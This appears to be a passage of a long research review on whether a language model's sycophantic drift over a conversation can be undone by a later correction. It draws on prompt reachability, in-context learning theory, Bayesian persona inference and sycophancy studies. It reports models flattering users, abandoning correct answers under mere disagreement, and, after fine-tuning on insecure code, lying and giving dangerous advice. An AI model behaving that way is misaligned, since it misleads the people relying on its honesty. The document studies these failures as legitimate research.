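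Facts can go into the question in both contexts, but reasons and wishes are harder to sort. If the novelist has explained that she can afford the loss and wants to see her book in print, an honest assistant should still tell her that she will probably lose money, but it need not advise against the plan. A better target than $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is therefore $p_\theta(y \mid x, g)$, where $g$ is the part of the conversation that should influence the answer. It includes the facts, good reasons and legitimate requests, but not the hurt feelings or the rewards for praise. People who disagree about what belongs in $g$ will also disagree about whether a repair succeeded.

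A repair can move a model past its clean-context baseline. When Shnaidman left the pressure in place and added trusted evidence for the right answer, the models assigned the wrong answer a lower probability than they did in a clean context.

### Which answers added text can reach

Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system such as an aircraft, gives a more precise way to ask what a correction can achieve. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) applied it to prompts. They call an output reachable from a fixed text if some control text of at most $k$ tokens makes the model produce it. For the novelist, the fixed text is the thirty turns, the control text is her correction, and the output is honest advice.

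Being able to restore the original answer to one question is a weak requirement, though. "Advise me against printing" may well produce the warning, but only by dictating the answer. Reversing a change in values takes one message that works for all the relevant questions, including those the user has not thought of, which is much harder than finding a separate message for each.

The main theorem concerns a single attention layer. It splits the layer's output into a part that comes from the fixed text and a part that comes from the control text. A target output is unreachable if, at any position $i$ in the fixed text,

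$$\lVert Y^{\max,i}_{x,\perp} \rVert > k\,\gamma_i$$

The left side is the size of the fixed text's contribution in directions other than the target's. The right side is the most that $k$ control tokens can cancel, where $\gamma_i$ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and a limit on the size of the token vectors. The right side grows with $k$, so a longer correction may reach targets that a shorter one cannot. When the inequality does not hold, the target may or may not be reachable.

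The theorem does not extend to a full model, which stacks many such layers with other components in between. It also concerns the layer's outputs at the positions of the fixed text when the control text comes before it. In a chat model, the novelist's correction comes after the thirty turns, so it cannot change their activations. The theorem is closer to the case of a developer who rewrites the system prompt above an existing conversation.

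Bhargava and colleagues experimented on whole models, again with the control text in front. They used automatic search to look for up to ten tokens that would make a chosen token the model's most likely next one after a short passage from Wikipedia. The search succeeded at least 97% of the time when the target was the token that actually followed the passage, and at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens the model already ranked most likely. For targets drawn from the model's whole ranking, the rate for Falcon-7b was 46%, although a few tokens were sometimes enough to make one of the least likely continuations the most likely. A failed search does not prove that a target is unreachable. The researchers left longer outputs, chat and control over the full set of probabilities to future work, so their results are relevant at most to restoring the same answer, and only when that answer is one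 token long.

A single message may be the wrong way to reverse drift. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) argue in *Controllable AI* that reliable behaviour requires a feedback mechanism that measures what the model is doing as it runs and keeps correcting it. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) tried a simple version of this in dialogue in *GenCtrl*. They asked three small models for a story with a given degree of formality between 0 and 1, scored the result, and told the model how far off it was and in which direction. They counted a degree of formality as controllable if the model could reach it from at least 90% of the starting contexts.

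After five turns of feedback, none of the three models could reach the full range of formality. When the first request included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still could not. The models also tended to overshoot the target, much as the novelist's assistant might swing from flattery to cruelty. Formality is a matter of tone, not values, and the dialogues began neutrally, so a model that had already drifted might be harder to steer.

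## In-context learning as implicit optimization

Fine-tuning usually works by gradient descent. The training program measures the model's error on some examples, computes how a small change to each weight would alter that error, and moves every weight a short step in the direction that reduces it. No such program runs during a conversation, but since 2022 several research groups have shown that reading a context can have the same effect as training steps. On this view, the novelist's thirty turns act like a short period of training in flattery, and her plea at turn 31 acts like a little more training in the opposite direction. The mathematics behind the comparison leaves open whether that plea can reverse the drift, even though thirty turns came before it.

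### A forward pass that equals a training step

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. In a very simple case it can match a training step exactly, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022). Their context contains $N$ examples, each a pair of an input $x_i$ and a target $y_i$, followed by a new input $x$ whose target the model has to predict. Suppose a separate program fitted a linear model $y = Wx$ to the same examples. One step of gradient descent on the average squared error, with step size $\eta$, would change $W$ by

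$$\Delta W=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i-y_i)\,x_i^{T}$$

Multiplying this by $x$ gives the change in the new prediction. Each example contributes its error, $Wx_i-y_i$, weighted by $x_i^Tx$, which is large when the example's input resembles the new one. Attention computes a sum of the same form, with value vectors weighted by the match between query and key. If the keys are the example inputs, the query is the new input and the values are the errors, attention produces the same change as the training step. The researchers proved that a layer with suitable weights does this, although they had to leave out softmax.

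Von Oswald and colleagues also trained small attention-only networks on a stream of such tasks, mostly with ten examples each. A single layer learned to make the same predictions as one gradient step, and networks with more layers behaved like several steps. In this picture, the steps correspond to the network's layers, so a longer conversation adds examples but not steps. It is therefore misleading to think of each flattering turn as another round of training on top of the last. They expected their findings to explain only a limited part of how transformers learn from context.

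### Context as a change to one matrix

Real language models keep the softmax and train on text rather than on regression problems. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows an equivalence that holds for them too. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a small ordinary network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The MLP processes each token separately, so the context can influence it only through the attention layer's output.

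Let $a$ be the attention output for the current token without the context, and $a_C$ the output with it. The MLP starts by multiplying what it receives by a matrix of weights $W$. With the context, the result is $Wa_C$. A changed matrix could produce the same result from $a$ alone, and the smallest change that does so is

$$\Delta W=\frac{W(a_C-a)\,a^{T}}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}}$$

$\Delta W$ is a rank-one matrix, the product of one column and one row. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, 8,192 numbers determine all of the nearly 17 million entries of $\Delta W$. Adding $\Delta W$ does not change $W$'s effect on any vector perpendicular to $a$. Researchers call such a change a patch.

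Dherin and colleagues then added one token to the context at a time and followed how the patch changed. They could write each change as a step of gradient descent, with a different measure of error at every step. They concede that this is partly a matter of algebra, because one can write any sequence of additions to a matrix that way. The informative part is the size and direction of the steps. A token produces no step if it leaves the attention output unchanged, and a correction that brought the output all the way back from $a_C$ to $a$ would produce a step that cancels all the earlier ones. The formula does not determine how hard such a correction is to find.

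The researchers compared the patches with the weight changes from real fine-tuning on the same linear regression examples. The error fell in a similar way, and the two changes to the weights pointed in similar directions. Each further example altered the patch less than the one before, but all the examples in a task followed the same rule, so the later ones had little to add. The experiment did not test examples that contradict earlier ones, as the novelist's correction does, so it doesn't show that a correction at turn 31 comes too late to have much effect.

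### The exact update for Gemma

Current models differ from this simple block. In Gemma, Google's family of open models, each block rescales the vectors before the MLP reads them, and it lacks an adjustable term (the output bias) that the earlier proof needed. Goldwaser and colleagues derived the exact update for such blocks. If $z$ is the rescaled vector without the context and $z_C$ the one with it, each of the two matrices at the entrance of the MLP changes by

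$$\Delta W=\frac{W(z_C-z)\,z^{T}}{\lVert z\rVert^{2}}$$

The proof takes one line. Since $z^Tz=\lVert z\rVert^2$,

$$(W+\Delta W)z = Wz+W(z_C-z)\frac{z^{T}z}{\lVert z\rVert^{2}} = Wz_C$$

The patched matrix therefore produces the same output from the vector without context as the original matrix does from the vector with context, so the rest of the MLP's computation is the same.

One difference remains because the block also adds the attention output, which is $v$ without the context and $v_C$ with it, directly to the MLP's output. Changing the scaling factors $m$, which multiply the MLP's output entry by entry, makes up the missing $v_C-v$. If $h$ is the MLP's output before scaling, the factors change by $\Delta m=(v_C-v)/h$, where the division is also entry by entry and no entry of $h$ may be zero.

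The result extends to the whole network one block at a time. The first block receives the same token with or without the context, so a patch can make its output without the context match its output with it. The second block then receives identical input, so a patch can do the same there, and so on up to the last block.

Goldwaser and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 1B with a request for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars, as told by a slightly annoyed robot. The patched model received neither the request nor its own earlier output. Instead, new patches computed before each token stood in for that text. In bfloat16, a common compact number format, the patched model's top choice matched the original's for 87.5% of tokens. A more numerically stable version of the patch raised this to 100%, as did a more precise number format. The match also held when the context contained an image, and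 on Falcon-7B, which has a different design. Whenever the two models' choices differed, the researchers continued with the original's token, so one error could not lead to others.

These figures are less surprising than they look, because the program first runs the original model on the full context, records every block's output, and then chooses patches that reproduce those outputs. The experiment confirms that the algebra holds despite rounding errors in a real network, but the patched model could hardly have behaved differently. Goldwaser and colleagues add that a context can be equivalent to a patch without the transformer carrying out any such learning procedure.

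Dherin and colleagues' equation holds for any weights, so it applies to the novelist's assistant and equally to an untrained network with random weights, which has not learned to be honest. For the same reason, it holds whether a model recovers completely after a correction or never recovers. In both cases a patch matches the context, and the open question is how far the correction moves $z_C$ back towards $z$.

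### Why the patch does not last

The formula for the patch contains $z$, which belongs to the token the model is processing, so the next token needs its own patch. For example, suppose vectors have two entries, $W$ leaves its input unchanged, $z=(1,0)$ and $z_C=(1,1)$. The patch then adds the first entry of the input to the second entry of the output, which turns $(1,0)$ into $(1,1)$ as required. But it would do nothing for a next token with $z=(0,1)$, even if the flattering turns would have changed that vector a great deal.

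In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) reached the same conclusion independently for every position in a text, but tested it only on small regression models. The novelist's thirty turns therefore do not leave the model with weights that make it slightly more flattering, and her correction does not have to reverse any such training.

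A lasting patch has to be built separately. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) ran Gemma 3 1B on example texts with and without an instruction and recorded how the attention outputs differed. They then looked for the one fixed change to each block that best reproduced these differences across all the examples.

How well this worked depended on the task. The patched model added and multiplied short lists of numbers as accurately without the instruction as the original model did with it. When the task was to rewrite toxic comments politely, 6.2% of the patched model's output was toxic, compared with 6.7% of the instructed model's output and 90.5% of the comments themselves. But accuracy at naming a country's capital fell from 79% with the instruction to 47.6% with the patch. The patched model recalled 91% of a made-up dictionary with 32 entries, but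 its recall dropped considerably when the questions were worded differently from those used to build the patch.

Rewriting comments politely is a matter of tone, which is closer to values than capital cities are, so a general manner might be easier to turn into a fixed change than a set of facts. But one experiment on a small model is weak evidence for that. Later work has reduced the loss of accuracy on classification tasks. In *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*, Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026) fitted lasting changes to the attention layers and came close to the accuracy of models that had the examples in their context, across 12 benchmarks. They also needed a separate fitting procedure for a fixed set of examples, which an ordinary chat does not include.

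### Eight drifted examples and eight corrections

Suppose a context does act like gradient descent. That would settle little about whether drift is reversible, as an invented example with a single weight shows. Let $w$ be the strength of an assistant's flattery, from 0 (frank) to 1 (praises everything), starting at 0. The context contains eight drifted examples with target 1, followed by eight corrections with target 0. With a step size of 0.1, an example with target $t$ moves the weight by $0.1\,(t-w)$.

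| How the examples act | After eight drifted examples | After eight corrections |
|---|---|---|
| All gradients at the starting weight | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One step after another | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Average of all examples | 1.00 | 0.50 |

If the model computes every gradient at the starting weight, $w = 0$, each drifted example adds 0.1, and together they bring the weight to 0.80. A correction has a target of 0, which the starting weight already gives, so its error is zero and the weight stays at 0.80 however many corrections follow.

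With sequential steps, each example starts from the weight the last one left. The drifted examples raise the weight to $1-0.9^8=0.57$. Each correction now has a nonzero error and removes a tenth of what is left, so the weight falls to $0.57\times0.9^8=0.25$. In the averaging case, the model takes a single step of size 1 on the average error, which sets the weight to the average target. Adding the corrections therefore lowers the weight from 1 to 0.5. The corrections have no error of their own here either, and they help only by lowering the average target.

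Reducing the weight to 0.1 would take 17 corrections with sequential steps and 72 with averaging. If all gradients were computed at the starting weight, no number of corrections would be enough.

Each of these rules has some basis in the theory. Dherin and colleagues worked out a special case without the softmax, in which suitable weights make the patches add up to a single training step with every gradient taken at the starting weight. This is the rule that leaves 0.80. The sequential rule fits chat models and others in which tokens can draw only on earlier ones. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, describes a result that, under this restriction, the attention construction amounts to online gradient descent, which takes examples one at a time. Because its step size never shrinks, it may never settle on the best overall solution. This would help the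 novelist, since recent examples keep their influence. Averaging follows from von Oswald and colleagues' formula, which divides by $N$, and it resembles real attention, where the shares add up to one.

In the 0.80 case, a second layer could take another step from where the first one ended. The corrections do have an error at 0.80, so this step would lower the weight to 0.32. A third step would raise it to 0.61, and further steps would bring it closer to 0.5, the best fit to all sixteen examples, where half of the flattery would still remain.

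Stronger corrections could remove it altogether. If each of the eight corrections had a target of −1, which stands for exaggerated harshness, they would cancel the 0.80 exactly. But in a fresh conversation, the same corrections would push the weight to −0.80, so they would only offset the flattery.

The order of the examples changes the result only for sequential steps, which would end at 0.57 instead of 0.25 if the eight corrections came before the drifted examples.

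All three rules are forms of gradient descent, so even if context works like gradient descent, a correction could do nothing or could remove more than half of the drift. The example also treats a correction as one more demonstration of the right behaviour. But "Stop flattering me" is an instruction, which the regression models behind these theories never received. A model that has learned to follow instructions may respond to it far more strongly than to one example among sixteen.

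### Objections from real language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) object in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that the early theory shows what a transformer could do with suitable weights, not what trained language models do. The networks in that research were trained and tested on regression tasks, whereas a language model acquires in-context learning as a by-product of predicting ordinary text.

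The weights of real models don't seem to match the construction of von Oswald and colleagues either. In a model with the dimensions of LLaMA-7B, the construction would need key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, but the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. The construction also builds the number of examples into the weights, although a real model handles contexts of varying length.

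Their main argument is that if in-context learning is equivalent to some training algorithm, shuffling the examples must affect both equally. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples is unaffected by their order, because it adds up all the errors before updating the model. But order does affect language models learning in context. When the researchers gave LLaMA-7B the same eight news classification examples in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied more than those of a model fine-tuned on the same examples.

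Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) reply in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* that training on one example after another easily removes this discrepancy. The first and second rows of the calculation above differ in this way. But Shen and colleagues also tested two training methods that depend on order, stochastic gradient descent and Adam, and the model was still clearly more sensitive to the order of examples in its context than to their order in training. Sequential training may therefore be a better analogy for in-context learning, but still not a good one. Sensitivity to order also doesn't show that the latest examples count most, which the novelist would need to be true.

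Deutch and colleagues raise a more damaging objection of their own. In 2023, Dai and colleagues reported that examples in the context change a GPT model's activations in much the same direction as fine-tuning on those examples does. Deutch and colleagues found that the measure used for this comparison was flawed, because two random changes could score 0.25 on it if they were large enough. They corrected the measure and repeated the comparison with a model of 1.3 billion weights and an untrained copy of it.

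On the corrected scale, 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The trained model scored between 0.04 and 0.17 on five datasets, and the untrained one between 0.04 and 0.18. An untrained network cannot learn from examples in its context, so something other than learning produced these scores. A second measure, which compares changes in what the model attends to, gave the theory more support. The trained model scored higher on three of the five datasets, in one case by 0.31 to 0.05.

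The same researchers noticed that information flows differently during in-context learning than during fine-tuning. In a forward pass, each layer receives information only from the layers before it. In fine-tuning, the change to a layer also depends on the layers after it, because the error at the output travels backwards through the network. When they trained each layer separately, without this backward flow, the average similarity to in-context learning rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still much closer to unrelated than to identical.

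They also point out that "gradient descent" has had two meanings in this debate. Von Oswald and colleagues mean steps that improve a small linear model represented inside the network, while Dai and colleagues mean changes to the network itself, like those made by fine-tuning. Evidence for either claim doesn't support the other, and only the claim by Dai and colleagues would make thirty turns of flattery comparable to fine-tuning on flattery.

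### What the objections leave standing

None of this refutes the exact results from 2025 and 2026. The patch is computed from the actual context in its actual order, so it is as sensitive to order as the model is. It also follows the flow of information, because the program builds it from the first block to the last. The theorems don't require a trained network, so they are consistent with similar scores for trained and untrained models.

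The objections instead apply to the further claim that these patches amount to the kind of learning that fine-tuning produces. Dherin and colleagues draw their direct evidence for this claim from regression, which Shen and colleagues consider unrepresentative. Their special case without the softmax also depends on hand-picked weights and shows only that a model could learn this way.

Later evidence from language models points to a real difference between in-context learning and fine-tuning. In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025), two of whom also raised the order objection, gave Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models a set of examples in the context and fine-tuned copies of the models on the same examples. They then compared the activations where the models produced their answers. The activations were fairly similar near the first and last layers but differed in the middle ones, where the researchers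 expect a model to process the examples more abstractly.

The difference also showed in the models' confidence. With four examples of news classification, Qwen3-4B was 30% accurate when the examples were in the context and 28% accurate after fine-tuning. But its confidence was off by an average of 13 percentage points with the examples in the context and 52 after fine-tuning. Context and fine-tuning can thus lead to similar answers with very different probabilities, and a correction that works for one may not work for the other.

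Mishra and colleagues brought fine-tuning closer to in-context learning by first training the weights to reproduce the activations that in-context examples produce, and only then fine-tuning the model on the answers. This made the fine-tuned models more accurate on most tasks. Changes to the weights can therefore approximate the effect of a context, but ordinary fine-tuning does not produce those changes.

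Some other theories of in-context learning don't involve gradient descent. In the Bayesian theory, for example, the model treats its context as evidence. *The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) compared three language models with simple classifiers that learned from the same examples, on six sets of texts. On average, the models behaved more like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the stored examples most similar to the new case, than like a classifier trained by gradient descent. When the examples had little to do with the question, the models did better than either classifier, probably because they could rely on what they had learned in training.

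These were classification tasks that didn't involve values. If something similar holds in conversation, a correction should work best on questions similar to the one that prompted it. A complaint about flattery in the advice on printing would help more with the next question about printing than with the novelist's question about whether to leave her job.

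## In-context learning as weighing evidence

Language models learn from text by many kinds of writer, and each writer tends to stay in character, so a letter that begins with flattery will probably continue with it. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argued that a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading to predict the next word well, and that in-context learning is the same inference applied to a prompt.

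On this account, the novelist's thirty turns are evidence about which of the characters the assistant can already play belongs in this conversation. They don't train it to flatter her, even implicitly. Her plea for bluntness is further evidence, this time in favor of a blunter character.

### Prior plus evidence

Let $d$ be the drifted persona (the flatterer), $h$ the honest one, and $c$ the conversation so far. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

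$$p(d\mid c)=\frac{p(d)\,p(c\mid d)}{p(c)}$$

The same holds for $h$. Dividing one equation by the other removes $p(c)$, and taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

$$\log\frac{p(d\mid c)}{p(h\mid c)}=\log\frac{p(d)}{p(h)}+\log\frac{p(c\mid d)}{p(c\mid h)}$$

The first term on the right is the prior, which is how strongly training has made the model favour one persona before the conversation starts. The second is the evidence, which depends on how much more likely the conversation is with a flatterer than with an honest assistant. If the two terms sum to $z$ and these are the only two personas, the probability of the flatterer is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. That is 2% at $z=-4$, 50% at $z=0$ and 98% at $z=4$.

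If the exchanges are independent once the persona is known, their evidence adds up. An exchange that is three times as likely with a flatterer as with a non-flatterer adds $\log 3$, about 1.1, to the log odds that the persona is a flatterer. Ten such exchanges add about 11, which multiplies the odds by about 59,000. Equal and opposite pieces of evidence cancel, whichever comes first.

### Questionnaires with up to 128 examples

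In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) turned this account into a formula and fitted it to models that were taking on unpleasant characters. The characters were a psychopath, a narcissist, a Machiavellian, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. The researchers took sets of 1,000 statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want", and asked the model whether it would say them. Before the test question, the context contained up to 128 other questions with the answers the character would give. Half of the answers that matched the character were "yes" and half "no", so the model could not succeed by repeating one word.

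The researchers also steered the models, which means adding a fixed vector to the activations at one layer. They obtained the vector from the average difference between activations on answers that fit the character and answers that don't. Their formula for the log-odds of the character after $N$ examples is

$$z = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ is the prior, $m$ is the strength of the steering and $a$ is its effect per unit. The last term is the evidence, where $\gamma$ sets its strength and $\alpha$ makes it grow more slowly than the number of examples. If each example added the same amount of independent evidence, $\alpha$ would be 0. Bigelow and colleagues based the slower growth on earlier measurements of how models learn from long prompts, so this part of the formula is empirical and does not follow from Bayes' rule.

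As $N^{1-\alpha}$ grows, the formula predicts an S-shaped curve: the character barely shows at first, takes over quickly around 50%, and then levels off near certainty. Steering should move the whole curve to the left or right. Llama 3.1 8B behaved this way. When the researchers fitted the formula without some steering strengths and then predicted the model's answers at those strengths, the correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.98, averaged over the five characters. The formula also predicts the crossover, the number of examples at which the character becomes more likely than not:

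$$N^{*}=\left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The predicted crossovers correlated with the observed ones at 0.97.

These correlations are weaker evidence for the formula than they appear. Most of the strengths left out of the fitting were between or next to ones used in it, and many of the values are on the flat part of the curve near certainty. Each value is also an average over 100 random sets of examples, so a single conversation may follow the curve much less closely. The other models in the main comparison, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, are about as small as the Llama model, but the formula fitted the much larger Llama 3.1 70B equally well, and that model needed only a few examples to take on a character.

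There is also some evidence from inside a model. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) found that a language model's activations in the same persona setting could be described as a mixture of directions, one per persona. The proportions changed with the examples much as the personas' probabilities would under Bayes' rule.

The questionnaires come closer to measuring values than coin flips or trivia do, since they ask what a character would endorse. But they record only what the model states about itself, not what it would do.

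### A reminder worth −2

An invented example shows what the formula implies for a correction. Suppose the flatterer's prior log-odds are −4, $N$ flattering exchanges add $\sqrt{N}$, and each reminder to be honest subtracts 2, however long the conversation has been. The table gives the probability of the flatterer.

| Reminders | After 16 exchanges | After 64 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.98 |
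| One | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Two | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Three | 0.002 | 0.12 |
| Four | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

In a clean context, the probability of the flatterer persona is 0.02. After 16 exchanges, one reminder makes the honest persona much more likely than the flatterer again, and a second returns the flatterer's probability to 0.02. After 64 exchanges, the first reminder leaves that probability at 0.88, but the second and third each lower it by 38 percentage points. A user who stopped after the first would probably conclude that reminders don't work. If this account is right, the model can return to its original values as suddenly as it drifted from them, and a failed first attempt is weak evidence that further attempts will fail.

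The drift in the table is also never permanent. A finite conversation produces finite log-odds, so enough opposing evidence can always cancel them. The number of reminders needed grows with the history, from two to four in this example, but the model's behaviour may not reveal how many are needed. After 128 exchanges the flatterer's probability is 0.999, which no user could tell from 0.98, yet three reminders would lower it only to 0.79, when they would have lowered 0.98 to 0.12.

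Corrections can also take the form of examples of honest behaviour. The derivation behind the formula counts how many examples disagree with each persona, so it can be extended to a mixture. With $N$ flattering examples and $k$ honest ones, the evidence term becomes

$$\frac{\gamma\,(N-k)}{(N+k)^{\alpha}}$$

With the numbers above, after 64 flattering examples, it takes 27 honest ones to bring the probability of the flatterer below 50%, and 64 to restore it to its original value. Eight drifted examples and eight corrections would cancel exactly, whereas each of the three versions of gradient descent left some of the flattery in place.

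But Bigelow and colleagues did not test any of this. All of their examples pointed towards the character, so their data show how evidence accumulates in one direction, not what happens when later evidence points the other way. Their steering added a roughly constant amount to the log-odds, as the reminders do here, but they steered by adding a vector to the activations, so the result may not hold for reminders written in a chat.

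### When the evidence changes sides

The closest tests of a reversal use coins and dice. In one experiment in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, the context contained 50 flips of a coin that landed heads 75% of the time, followed by 50 flips at 25%. The models changed their predictions faster than a reasoner who gives every flip equal weight would. Their predictions fit better if each new flip multiplies the weight of all earlier flips by a fixed factor. The best-fitting factor was 0.88 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for the version trained to follow instructions.

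With a factor of 0.88, six new flips outweigh the fifty old ones, and with a factor of 0.47, one new flip is enough. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, found the same pattern when a die's favoured face or the mean of a series of numbers changed halfway through. The factor was below 1 for every model they tested, and again lower for models trained to follow instructions. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion weights.

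Such discounting would help the novelist, because the amount of evidence needed for a correction would soon stop growing with the length of the history. It would also make the correction fragile, since the next few flattering exchanges would outweigh it just as quickly. However, forgetting makes sense when predicting a coin that has visibly changed, and this result doesn't show whether models discount old evidence about their own persona in the same way.

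Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured how much new evidence an old belief can withstand. They gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, either a list of 64 coin flips or a sentence stating how many were heads. They then added sixteen new flips and calculated how many new flips would carry the same weight as the old belief. An ideal reasoner would give the old belief the weight of 64 flips in both cases, but the models gave it the weight of 20 to 53 flips after the list and 9 to 151 after the sentence. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When Llama 3.1 8B continued the sequence, its belief carried the weight of only 17 flips, and hardly more after 64 flips than after 32.

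A long record therefore weighs less than its length suggests, so the evidence needed for a correction may grow much more slowly than in the invented example. The form of the record also matters. If a developer's program replaces the flattering turns with a summary, the assistant might give the same advice but be far easier or far harder to correct. The difference disappeared when Li and colleagues had three of the models reason first. The models then wrote down the counts, and the same 64 flips carried the weight of 58 to 67 in either form.

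The layout of the new evidence also had a large effect. The sixteen new flips affected how Llama 3.1 8B continued the sequence when they were on their own line, but had no effect when Li and colleagues added them to the end of the line containing the old list. A correction buried in a long message might similarly have less effect than one that stands alone, but coin flips are weak evidence for that.

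Equally strong pieces of evidence can have unequal effects. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence evolves* (2026) compared matched pieces of evidence that a patient was getting better or worse. When the evidence was strong, bad news moved the models' estimates proportionally further than good news in 67% of cases, and good news moved them further in 27%. If models also respond more strongly to examples of honesty than to examples of flattery, or the reverse, equal numbers of each would not cancel out.

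Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, found two opposite biases that would both affect a correction. They asked Gemma 3 12B for the latitudes of cities, then gave it advice from another model with a stated accuracy. Advice that contradicted Gemma's answer lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, while advice that agreed had almost exactly the right effect. But Gemma was less likely to change its mind when its earlier answer was visible. Contrary advice changed its mind in 39% of those cases, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. The assistant may therefore give the novelist's objection too much weight, while the praise it has already written makes it less likely to change its mind.

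### Is it inference at all?

The order of ten flips of the same coin doesn't matter to an ideal reasoner. Order does affect models, as the experiments with shuffled examples showed, and it also affected the small networks that Xie and colleagues trained. This refutes the simplest version of the account but not every version, because order can be informative in a conversation. A request for honesty may show that the user has changed her mind if it comes after thirty compliments, but not if it comes before them. A reasoner who allows for such changes should give recent evidence more weight.

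Real conversations also lack a natural $N$. *Belief Dynamics* could count examples because each was one question with one answer. *Stories in Space* (2026) found that a model's beliefs about ordinary text also follow smooth paths, but that the amount of evidence varies enormously from one passage to another. One remark about how much the book means to the novelist might outweigh ten polite thanks, and nobody knows their relative weights in advance. An S-shaped curve also doesn't prove that the model is making inferences. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) fits the same kind of formula to investigate whether a model is accumulating evidence about a hidden structure or merely copying recent tokens.

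The most serious challenge comes from research on sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 model versions from five lineages, ranging from raw text predictors to finished assistants, on factual multiple-choice questions. They first measured how strongly a model favored its correct answer, as the log-odds of that answer against a particular wrong one. Then they measured how much of this lead a claim such as "I think the answer is B" removed.

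When the claim appeared in the same message as the question, the results fitted the account fairly well. The claim reduced the answer's lead by a similar amount at every level of firmness. That amount varied by a factor of two or three at most, while the leads themselves grew much more. The reminder example assumes a fixed push of this kind. As the formula predicts, the claim overturned loosely held answers far more often than firm ones.

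But some of that push did not come from evidence. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" gives the model no reason to choose B, yet it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. A claim for B from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time" is evidence against B, but it still made the models more likely to choose B.

The account fit the results much less well when the researchers sent the same claim as a reply to the model's answer. In the fine-tuned models, the claim overturned 61% to 100% of correct answers, compared with 12% to 52% when it came with the question. In most of these models, holding an answer firmly did little to prevent this. Among the fifth of answers that each model held most firmly, the claim overturned all of them in the fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and nearly all in the Mistral and Llama 3.1 assistants. Yao and colleagues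 conclude that these models comply with the user's disagreement instead of weighing it. In the Qwen 2.5 assistant, however, the claim overturned nearly all of the least firmly held answers but only about a quarter of the most firmly held.

Very strong evidence would also overturn firm and loose answers alike, so the pattern alone does not rule out inference. But an "I think" without any reason should not count as very strong evidence, and the same words had a much smaller effect when they came with the question. The raw text predictors mostly kept their answers when the user only objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The fine-tuned versions gave theirs up more often at every level of firmness, apparently because training had made them more likely to yield.

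These tests covered facts, mainly in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and lasted only two turns. If assistants also yield to the user on values, the length of the conversation would hardly matter, and the reminder in the table would work as well after 64 exchanges as after 16, instead of failing. The novelist would get her blunt answer at turn 31, but the assistant could back down at turn 32 if she replied that she thinks the plan is sound.

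## Whether context changes values the way fine-tuning does

Suppose the maker of the novelist's assistant had fine-tuned it on thousands of flattering book reviews, and it now praised every plan that any user brought to it. Few people would expect one blunt message from a user to cure it. If thirty turns of flattery change a model in the same way as that training, the novelist's message at turn 31 looks just as hopeless. Written out in steps, the argument is:

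1. A context has the same effect on a model as some change to its weights.
2. Changes to the weights can shift a model's values broadly, far beyond the subject of the training.
3. Such shifts are hard to train away.
4. Therefore, drift caused by context is hard to undo.

The mathematics of implicit weight updates supports the first premise, though the update that matches a context differs from token to token. The second and third premises need experiments, and most of the evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns a narrow bad behaviour starts to behave badly more broadly.

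### How narrow training spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code that users had not asked for and were not warned about. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. A copy trained on secure code did not do this. Another copy was trained on the same insecure code, but with users requesting it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. It did not behave this way on the standard test questions either. The insecure code seems to have affected the model mainly through what it implied about the assistant that wrote it.

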